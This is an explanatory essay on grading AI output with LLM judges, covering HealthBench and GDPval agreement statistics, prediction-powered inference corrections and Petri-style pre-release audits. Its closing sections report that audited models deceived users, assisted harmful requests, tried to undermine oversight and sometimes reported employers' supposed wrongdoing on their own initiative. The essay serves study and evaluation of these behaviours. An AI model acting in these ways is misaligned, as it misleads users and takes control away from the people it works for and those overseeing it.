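HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians from 60 countries, 262 in total, wrote the criteria for grading the replies. There are 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" cover important behaviours that recur across many. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a reply should not do.

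The judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It does this separately for every criterion. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the test, describes how the verdicts become a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Penalties can make a single reply's score negative, but a model's overall score cannot go below zero.

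Suppose a user took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and still has a headache. The model tells the user to wait at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and adds that a cold-and-flu sachet may help in the meantime.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to wait at least four hours between doses | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Warns that other medicines may contain paracetamol | +5 | No | 0 |
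| Suggests more paracetamol before the next dose is due | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is (7 + 0 − 6) / (7 + 5), or 0.08. The third verdict depends on the fact that cold-and-flu sachets usually contain paracetamol. If the judge misses this, the same reply scores 7/12, or 0.58. A physician might also hesitate over this verdict, because the reply doesn't mention paracetamol in the sachet and some products don't contain it.

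### How closely the grader matches physicians

To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a reply met one of the consensus criteria. The verdicts covered 29,511 pairs of reply and criterion, most of them judged by two physicians. OpenAI measured agreement with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which gives both verdicts equal weight even though physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while a judge that always answered "met" would score 0.44.

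*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' verdicts and found that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. It also cites OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. Those figures are probably macro-F1 scores too, because two physicians gave the same verdict about 78% of the time on average, which is above that range.

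Based on these figures, two physicians would have a macro-F1 of about 0.69 with each other, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would. But because most criteria are met, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38. When one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time.

A grader could score higher than GPT-4.1 even with these labels. One that matched every unanimous verdict would score about 0.85, even though it could match only one physician when a pair disagreed. Judging from its score, GPT-4.1 contradicted roughly one unanimous verdict in eight, assuming it marked about as many criteria "met" as the physicians did. OpenAI's result therefore supports using GPT-4.1 in place of a single physician, but not in place of a panel.

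Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed mostly about borderline replies. The disagreement didn't come from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the seven most unusual physicians barely changed how often the rest disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test designers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but probably not by much, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

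### Repeating the test with the same judge and a weaker one

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers first repeated OpenAI's check of the grader on 3,000 cases and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. They used the same model and physician verdicts, so the match confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence that the verdicts are right.

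In their study, this check covers little of the score. Of the 41,180 criteria they graded, 85% applied to only one conversation each, but the physicians judged only the consensus criteria. The grader may do better on the conversation-specific criteria if they are more concrete, or worse if they require more medical knowledge.

Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model:

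| Model tested | OpenAI's score | Score with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The models stayed in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst shrank by about a third. A less accurate judge would have this effect, because its errors raise the scores of weak replies and lower those of good ones. The individual differences are uncertain because the last four rerun scores come from 250 conversations each, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, and the rerun used a later version of Gemini. The change was much larger on a harder subset of HealthBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Developers can't safely compare HealthBench scores from different judges or use a fixed passing score without naming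 the judge.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a follow-up, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). It uses conversations that physicians wrote with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, covering advice on patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise the criteria for each conversation. Their revisions should catch poorly chosen criteria, but an AI judge can still misapply a good one.

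### Comparing whole pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A professional and a model both do each task, and other experts in the occupation compare the results without being told which is which. Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, so the researchers also built an automated grader for a public subset of 220 tasks.

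GDPval's grader receives the request, its reference files and both pieces of work, and decides which piece is better. Patwardhan and colleagues say in a later version of their paper that the grader also receives a rubric written by experts. Both GDPval and HealthBench use written criteria, but HealthBench judges each criterion separately and adds up fixed points, while GDPval's grader decides how much each consideration matters.

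The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement between the grader and an expert is $1 - |H - A|$, where $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ is the grader's, each equal to 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins. A tie against a win therefore counts as half agreement.

The 66% agreement rate doesn't show how good OpenAI's grader is, because experts usually preferred the human's work. Across five of the seven models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1, the model's work won only about a third of the time on average. A grader that always chose the human's work would have agreed with experts on about 67% of those comparisons. To judge the grader, developers need to know whether it ranks models as experts do and how often it picks the model's work when experts prefer it.

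The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest self-preference as a reason. Some drop would be expected anyway, because good work is harder for any grader to tell apart from a professional's. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement when grading other companies' models, which supports the self-preference explanation. This makes it a particularly poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with competitors'.

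The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech. The researchers still recommend comparison by experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute for it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) also says that the grader is less reliable than experts and that the company doesn't use it to replace them.

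In one widely used version of the test, run outside OpenAI, AI judges do all the grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a ranking that uses all 220 public tasks and a panel of AI judges. The panel has three judges and replaced a single judge in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. These rankings are not interchangeable with results from OpenAI's expert graders.

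### Whether checkable criteria make judges better

A common explanation for AI judges' good results in expert fields is that experts have already decided what a good answer must contain, so the judge only has to check for it. The strongest support comes from *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks with pass-or-fail criteria. Its judge agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts (kappa 0.91), while people agreed with each other on 99.8%. The judge reached this agreement without seeing the task's input files, which the human raters could see, so the criteria apparently contained nearly everything needed for grading.

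| Test | What the judge decides | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether the work passes each criterion | 96% | 99.8% |
| HealthBench | Whether the reply meets each criterion | about 79% (estimate) | about 78% |
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 66% | 71% |

Judges agreed with experts most on the test where experts agreed most with each other. But written criteria alone do not ensure close agreement. The 79% estimate for HealthBench, which again assumes that GPT-4.1 marked as many criteria "met" as the physicians did, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. If each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, the 2024 figures for dietitians and psychologists correspond to kappas of 0.36 and 0.28. Much of the apparent improvement from 68% to 79% therefore comes from the mix of labels, and newer models may explain some of the rest.

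Whether two experts would apply a criterion the same way seems to matter more. For example, experts can easily disagree about whether a reply explains the risks clearly, but not about whether it gives the four-hour gap between doses. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the tests differ in tasks, models and raters. A proper test would have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the criteria.

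The choice of experts also affects how well a judge scores. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, a GPT-5.1 judge had a macro-F1 of 0.779 when compared with a mostly junior group of physicians and 0.738 when compared with a mostly senior group. Difficult cases often involved plausible replies that only implied something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

Experts don't always choose the same criteria either. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same case typically differed by 3.6 criteria. The AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. Only 40% were within 10 points of the human score.

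Yet when people reviewed the judge's grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Both results can be true because an open-ended answer may have several defensible grades. But people are also more likely to accept a reasonable-looking grade than to arrive at it themselves. A developer who only asks experts to approve a judge's grades will probably overestimate how well the judge agrees with them.

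### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. In HealthBench, a dangerous mistake lowers the score only if one of the criteria applies to it. The criteria also favour thorough replies, since 39% concern completeness and only 8% concern communication. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13, less than the 0.16 that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They probably scored lower because their replies were shorter and left out many of the listed items, not because their advice was worse. A HealthBench score is therefore a better measure of how much of the expected content a reply includes than of how much the reply would help a patient.

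Comparing whole pieces of work avoids this problem but loses information about how serious a mistake is. In GDPval, other experts reviewed cases where GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. They most often rated GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker, but they rated about 3% of the cases catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that could cause physical harm. A win rate counts both kinds of loss the same. A rubric can penalize a dangerous mistake more heavily, provided its writers anticipated it.

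Experts have found it hard to write adequate criteria for some work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design and game development. They first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So trained evaluators instead compared the AI's work with the original professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers also used people because graders had to open and inspect dozens of file types, which they thought automated graders could not do as of October 2025.

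The human graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable. The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each accepted 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. The same agreement rate would be much stronger evidence today. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model completed 41.3% of the projects, and two graders who each accepted that share at random would agree only about 52% of the time.

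Interpreting what people mean is also hard to reduce to a checklist. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models interpreted excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The AI judge's scores followed the broad differences people saw between the models, but often failed to capture nuance and non-literal meaning in individual excerpts. The researchers recommend using such judges to rule out weak models, not to replace people. Their evidence is limited because people rated only 12 interpretations per model and used different criteria from the judge.

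### Choosing a judge before experts have graded anything

Developers sometimes need a judge before they have any expert verdicts to test it against. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to narrow the choice of judge, using an AI coach for dental hygiene students as its example. The researchers trained two small models as coaches, each on three amounts of data, and had five judges score 1,200 of the coaches' responses on seven measures, such as correctness and safety. Another AI model wrote the training examples and reference answers, and no dental expert checked them.

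The procedure has six stages. Developers:

1. decide what the judge should measure;
2. check its scores for missing or unusable values;
3. compare it with two large commercial judges;
4. test whether it favours models from its own family;
5. see whether the choice of coach depends on the judge;
6. compare the remaining judges with experts.

The second stage revealed a fault without expert labels. In 35 responses, the coach kept writing until it reached its length limit, nearly always adding repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four judges gave these responses much lower scores for relevance. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, gave them an average of 0.979, compared with 0.992 for normal responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two commercial judges, rated the faulty responses slightly more complete than the normal ones.

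The third stage is less convincing. Two of the three smaller judges passed on six of the seven measures, but they only had to agree with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. That standard was low, with rank correlations from 0.34 for safety to 0.58 for correctness. A judge also passed if the data were too noisy to show that it fell short, so more judges would pass with a smaller sample. On relevance, for example, Gemma-4-31B's correlation was 0.16 below the standard, but it passed because the margin of error on that gap just included zero.

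The judges also differed greatly in strictness. Their average correctness scores for one coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but no judge scored the two coaches more than 0.04 apart. Whether a coach reached a fixed passing score would therefore depend mainly on which judge the developer chose. None of the judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family, but the study also found no clear difference between the two coaches.

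These checks can save experts from spending time on plainly faulty judges, but they can't show that the remaining judges are right. DeShong and colleagues have not yet run the final stage, so nobody knows whether the judges that passed can recognise unsafe dental advice.

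## Correcting a biased judge with a small human sample

Once people have graded some of the answers, a developer can use their grades to correct a judge as well as to test it. The developer measures how much the judge's scores on those answers differ from people's on average, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall result. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It corrects averages, such as a model's pass rate or the gap between two versions of a product, but it can't identify which of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong.

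### A judge that hid an improvement

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives the example of a student building an AI tool for practising job interviews. The tool's written feedback is too long, so the student adds about two dozen rules on plain writing to its instructions. The student runs the old and new versions on 60 practice sessions, and a judge scores each piece of feedback out of 25. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have made no difference.

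But the judge favours longer text, and the rules make the feedback shorter. The student scores 15 randomly chosen pieces of feedback from each version by hand, without knowing which version each came from. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, uses these scores to correct the judge's. The new version is now 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The usual check of how closely the judge's scores agree with the student's would not have revealed the problem, because agreement was high (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

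Arawjo constructed this case from real writing rules and simulated scores. In the simulation, the new version was truly 1.5 points better, but the judge's length bias cancelled most of the gain. The case shows that a correction can reverse a verdict, but it doesn't show how often bias in real judges hides improvements. Across 60 random repetitions, the corrected gap averaged 1.46 points, very close to the true value. But with so few labels, single estimates varied a lot, and the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of repetitions.

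Arawjo's other example uses real scores. Trained raters had scored 860 essays by US students learning English, and their scores showed no significant difference between four essay topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six AI judges scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low, which made the difference between topics significant (p = 0.0002). This happened even though the panel and the raters had a respectable weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. After correction with that sample, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

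Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of labelled essays. The corrected scores led to a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as the human labels alone, so the human labels were enough to prevent the error. Adding the judges' scores made the estimate more precise, as if people had labelled about 47 essays per topic instead of 30.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with humans. When Arawjo simulated judges that used rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37%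 of the time, compared with the 5% that researchers normally accept.

### How the correction works

Suppose a judge has scored $N$ answers and people have labelled a random $n$ of them. Let $J_i$ be the judge's score for answer $i$ and $H_i$ the human score. The developer wants to know the average human score over all $N$ answers.

The average of the judge's scores is very precise if $N$ is large, but it includes the judge's average error. The developer can estimate that error from the labelled answers by averaging the difference $H_i - J_i$. Because the sample is random, its average difference should be close to the average over all the answers. Adding it to the judge's average gives the PPI estimate:

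$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (H_i - J_i)$$

If the judge is too generous, the second term is negative and lowers the result. The developer doesn't need to know why the judge is too generous. The estimate's variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

Collecting more judge scores shrinks only the first term, which is usually tiny. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. If the judge scores every answer exactly two points too high, the correction removes the error completely. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\text{Var}(H)/n$, so this form of the correction helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the human scores do.

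For example, suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 24 (12%) and wrongly failed 6 (3%). The difference $H_i - J_i$ is −1 for the 24, +1 for the 6 and 0 for the other 170, so it averages −0.09. The corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 71%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.15 - 0.09^2}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

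or 2.7 percentage points. If people also passed 71% of the sample, their labels alone would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29/200}$, or 3.2 points. With the judge's help, about 140 labels would be as precise as 200 without it, a saving of 30%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{labelled}})$$

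With $\lambda = 0$ the developer uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the same as before. In the example, people accept 85% of the answers that the judge passes and 15% of those it fails. A pass from the judge raises the chance of a human pass by 0.70, not 1, and the best weight is close to that, at 0.69. This weight cuts the standard error to 2.5 points, so about 125 labels would give the same precision as 200. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that no standard method does better for pass-or-fail scores in large samples. In small samples, the weight is uncertain because the developer has to estimate it from the same few labels.

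*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies an older correction to AI judges, based on the judge's two error rates. Here the judge passes 95.8% of good answers and 41.4% of bad ones. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge should pass $0.958\,\theta + 0.414\,(1-\theta)$ of all answers. Setting this equal to the 0.80 it actually passed gives a true pass rate of 71%, as before.

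| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 71% | 3.2 points |
| PPI | 71% | 2.7 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 71% | 2.5 points |
| Correction from error rates | 71% | 4.2 points |

The judge alone gives the wrong answer but has by far the smallest standard error, because a standard error doesn't include bias. Correcting for the judge's error rates does worse than using no judge at all, because it ignores how many of the labelled answers people passed. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples this correction always has higher variance than PPI. This correction is still useful when the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

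### What the correction requires

People must label a random sample. If they label only answers that users complained about, they will probably find unusually many wrong passes, and the correction will be too large. The developer also can't use the same labelled answers to improve the judge. Rewriting the judge's instructions to fix mistakes on those answers makes it look more accurate than it is on other answers, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments, such as looking through the disagreements and changing the prompt, have this effect.

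The human labels must also be accurate, because the correction treats them as correct. If the labellers also favour longer answers, the corrected score will still be biased towards them. Random errors are less harmful, since they mostly widen the confidence interval. When experts often disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did, the corrected score estimates what a typical expert would say, which may differ from what a panel would decide after discussion.

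The number of human labels needed depends on the analysis. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version compared, and evalstats does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which estimated the coefficients of statistical models instead of simple averages, found that corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 labels. Small samples are especially misleading when the judge's scores match every human label. The correction is then zero and adds no uncertainty to the estimate, but a judge that is right on 30 out of 30 labeled answers could still be wrong on nearly 10% of the rest.

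Each system in a comparison needs its own correction if the judge's bias differs between them. In the interview example, the judge overrated the long feedback relative to the short. A single correction, averaged over both versions, would have moved both scores by the same amount and left the gap near zero. Separate corrections require many labels, since comparing ten models with 200 labels each takes 2,000. Where two versions answer the same prompts, having people label both answers to each selected prompt cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts.

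Without separate corrections, even an accurate judge can rank models badly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose several models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. The paper reports a milder version with real models. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of a large multiple-choice test correctly, but when its answers were used as the key, the order of the ten best models was heavily scrambled.

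### Why the savings are limited

The correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones determines how many labels PPI can save. With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the judge. In the example above, $\rho^2$ is 0.38 and $\tau$ is about 1.6. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 and $\tau$ can't exceed 2. At best, then, the judge halves the number of labels, however many answers it scores.

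The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are good answers that it rejects. It then passes 80% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects 20%, of which half are correct. Only the rejected answers still need human labels to estimate how many are correct. This reduces the variance from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

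If the judge's mistakes are instead split evenly between rejecting good answers and passing bad ones, each human label is worth only about 1.25 labels used without the judge. A judge that passed everything would be right just as often but save no labels. As the model and the judge both become more accurate, the best case approaches 2 labels without reaching it.

The proof assumes that:

- scores are pass or fail, and the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time;
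- people label a uniformly random sample;
- the estimate has to be unbiased, and uses only the two sets of verdicts, without modelling which questions are hard.

"No more accurate" means that the judge's rate of agreement with the true verdicts is no higher than the model's success rate. These rates are most comparable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues showed that the limit also holds for PPI when the judge gives probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, so a judge with half as many could in principle cut the labels to a quarter. The worked example falls under this looser limit, because the judge errs on 15% of answers and the model on 29%, but it still saves less than half of the labels.

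Experiments gave similar results. On the multiple-choice test, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor, which slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, a model somewhat weaker than its judge.

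Later work has mostly built on the theorem. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), for example, cites it as an analysis of why the correlation matters so much. Arawjo found gains of about 1.5 times at a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 and 2.3 times at 0.6, and advises against using a judge when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. For pass-or-fail scores, a $\rho^2$ of 0.6 is possible only if the judge is more accurate than the model.

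A developer can make a judge more accurate without using a stronger model by making the judging easier, for example by supplying reference answers or an expert's rubric. Where experts' time is expensive, as in GDPval, even saving well under half of it can be worthwhile. But the limit becomes harder to avoid as models improve, because a judge that errs on 5% of answers is more accurate than a model that fails on 20% but less accurate than one that fails on 2%.

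### Choosing what people label

How many answers people should label depends partly on what their time costs. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share for an unweighted correction:

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H} \cdot \frac{E[(H-J)^2]}{\text{Var}(H) - E[(H-J)^2]}}$$

Here $c_J$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a judge's verdict and a human label, and $E[(H-J)^2]$ is the judge's average squared error. In the worked example, that error is 0.15 and the variance of the human labels, $\text{Var}(H)$, is 0.206, so if a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, people should label about 5% of the answers. If the error is about as large as the variance, the developer should use only human labels.

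Developers can also use the judge's scores to choose which answers people label. The simplest way is *stratified sampling*, in which developers divide the answers into bands by score and people label a random sample from each, in proportion to the band's size. In the example, people would label 160 answers that the judge passed and 40 that it failed. If they accept 85% of the first group and 15% of the second, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%. Its standard error is 2.5 points, the same as for PPI with the best weight, because both methods remove the variation that the judge's verdict explains.

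Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They hid the human labels and revealed only those that each method required. After they divided the answers into ten bands, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The method loses very little because every answer in a band has the same chance of selection and it needs no fitted weight. But the judge has to score all the answers before people start labelling.

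More advanced methods send people the answers that the judge is most likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an answer a higher chance of selection when they expect a larger error from the judge, and then reweight the results. An answer with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten similar ones, so any error found in it counts ten times. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of selection. In theory, this saves the most human labelling when the judge is reliable on some kinds of question but not others.

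The weakness is having to predict where the judge will be wrong. If the judge is confidently wrong on an answer with a 1% chance of selection, the error will usually be missed, but if the answer is selected, it will count as a hundred errors. Liu and colleagues found that one such method, designed to tolerate poor predictions, beat random selection for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems but beat simple stratified sampling for only four.

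Liu and colleagues also tried using a first round of labels to decide where to collect the rest. With some smoothing, this reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, it helped in only one of eight set-ups. More accurate scores for individual systems also didn't always help identify the best one. They therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands and adopting a more complex method only if it improves the result the developer needs.

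*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a cruder approach, in which humans label only the answers on which the AI reports the least confidence. This may be a good way to find mistakes, but it's a poor way to estimate how common they are. Answers on which the AI is confident are never labeled, so reweighting can't account for the errors among them.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: measuring how well a judge agrees with people in the first place. The method has several other AI models score all the answers, and draws 20 random subsets of them. It calculates how well the judge agrees with those models on each subset, then chooses the subset where the level of agreement is closest to that on the full set. People then label only that subset.

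Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, it saved up to $1,042 in experts' time. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The method also relies on the other AI models disagreeing with the judge on roughly the same answers as people do. If all the models share the judge's bias toward long answers, a subset can appear representative by their ratings and still contain too few of the answers on which people would disagree with the judge.

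## AI auditors that test models before release

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how it would act in situations it has not yet met, such as finding evidence of fraud in an employer's files. A judge can only grade behaviour that has already occurred, so AI auditors create these situations by playing the people involved and making up the documents and tools. Audits have found many kinds of bad behaviour that people could confirm by reading the transcripts. An audit that finds no bad behaviour is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have tested the wrong situations, the judge may have missed bad behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test.

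### How an audit works

The best-documented auditing tool is Petri, which Anthropic released after using earlier auditing agents to assess its Claude 4 models. An audit starts with a *seed instruction*, in which a person tells the auditor what scenario to set up and what to try. Among the questions in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is whether a model will knowingly endorse a bad idea when the user claims expertise. A harmless seed for this might tell the auditor to play a baker with twenty years' experience who plans to bake a wedding cake at double the usual temperature in half the time. The audit could then go as follows:

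1. The auditor writes standing instructions for a baking-supplies shop's assistant, invents a recipe-search tool and sends the baker's first message to the *target*, the model under test.
2. The target searches for a recipe. There is no recipe database, so the auditor makes up a result: two hours at 160 °C.
3. The target warns the baker that the outside will burn before the middle is cooked.
4. The auditor rewinds the conversation and mentions the baker's experience first. This time the target calls the plan a clever shortcut.
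5. The judge quotes the passages that matter, summarises them, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. It might give 8 for sycophancy and 1 for self-preservation.
6. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones.

Anthropic has the judge collect quotations first because its researchers have the impression, which they did not measure, that it then makes up far fewer details. They also noticed that judges sometimes scored a transcript as "misaligned behavior" when the written definition excluded it. Adding vaguer dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help, apparently because judges could then mark the transcript down on those instead.

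Because the auditor can rewind and try again, an audit is good at finding failures but poor at measuring how often they occur. If the target fails on 10% of attempts and the auditor makes five independent attempts, 41% of audits will find at least one failure. A user who asked once would see the failure only 10% of the time.

The auditor also needs a lot of guidance. Early versions asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or badgered the target until it misbehaved. A whistleblowing test was meant to show whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, but the auditor sometimes hinted at the idea by asking whether any authorities should know. The researchers improved the auditor by reading transcripts and rewriting its instructions. They still recommend detailed seeds, because models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

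### The pilot on 14 models

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models served as both auditor and judge: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every auditor ran every seed once on each target, producing 555 transcripts per target, and all five judges scored each transcript. The 14 targets together yielded 7,770 transcripts and 38,850 sets of scores.

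The audits brought out deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates the researchers found concerning. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the pilot is now more useful as evidence about the method than as a comparison of models.

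The whistleblowing tests show that the method can suggest reasons for a model's behavior that a whistleblowing score alone would not reveal. After reading transcripts from one model, the researchers listed four factors that might lead it to report its employer, then varied them one at a time across several models. Targets were more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked autonomously, and less likely when the company's leaders did not seem to be involved. Some also tried to report activities that the documents explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The targets were apparently responding in part to how closely the scenario resembled a story about wrongdoing.

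When the same judge scored the same transcript twice, its scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. This figure comes from preliminary experiments. It is high enough for sorting thousands of transcripts, but individual scores are still noisy. Under the usual assumptions about random error, a judge with a repeat correlation of $r$ cannot correlate with any outside standard, including human scores, at more than $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.89 for an $r$ of 0.80. Averaging $k$ scores from the same judge raises the repeat correlation to

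$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

so five scores would bring it from 0.80 to 0.95. Anthropic sees some benefit in the noise when researchers are exploring, because a judge that always gave the same score would also underrate the same transcripts every time.

### Judges that favour their own developer's models

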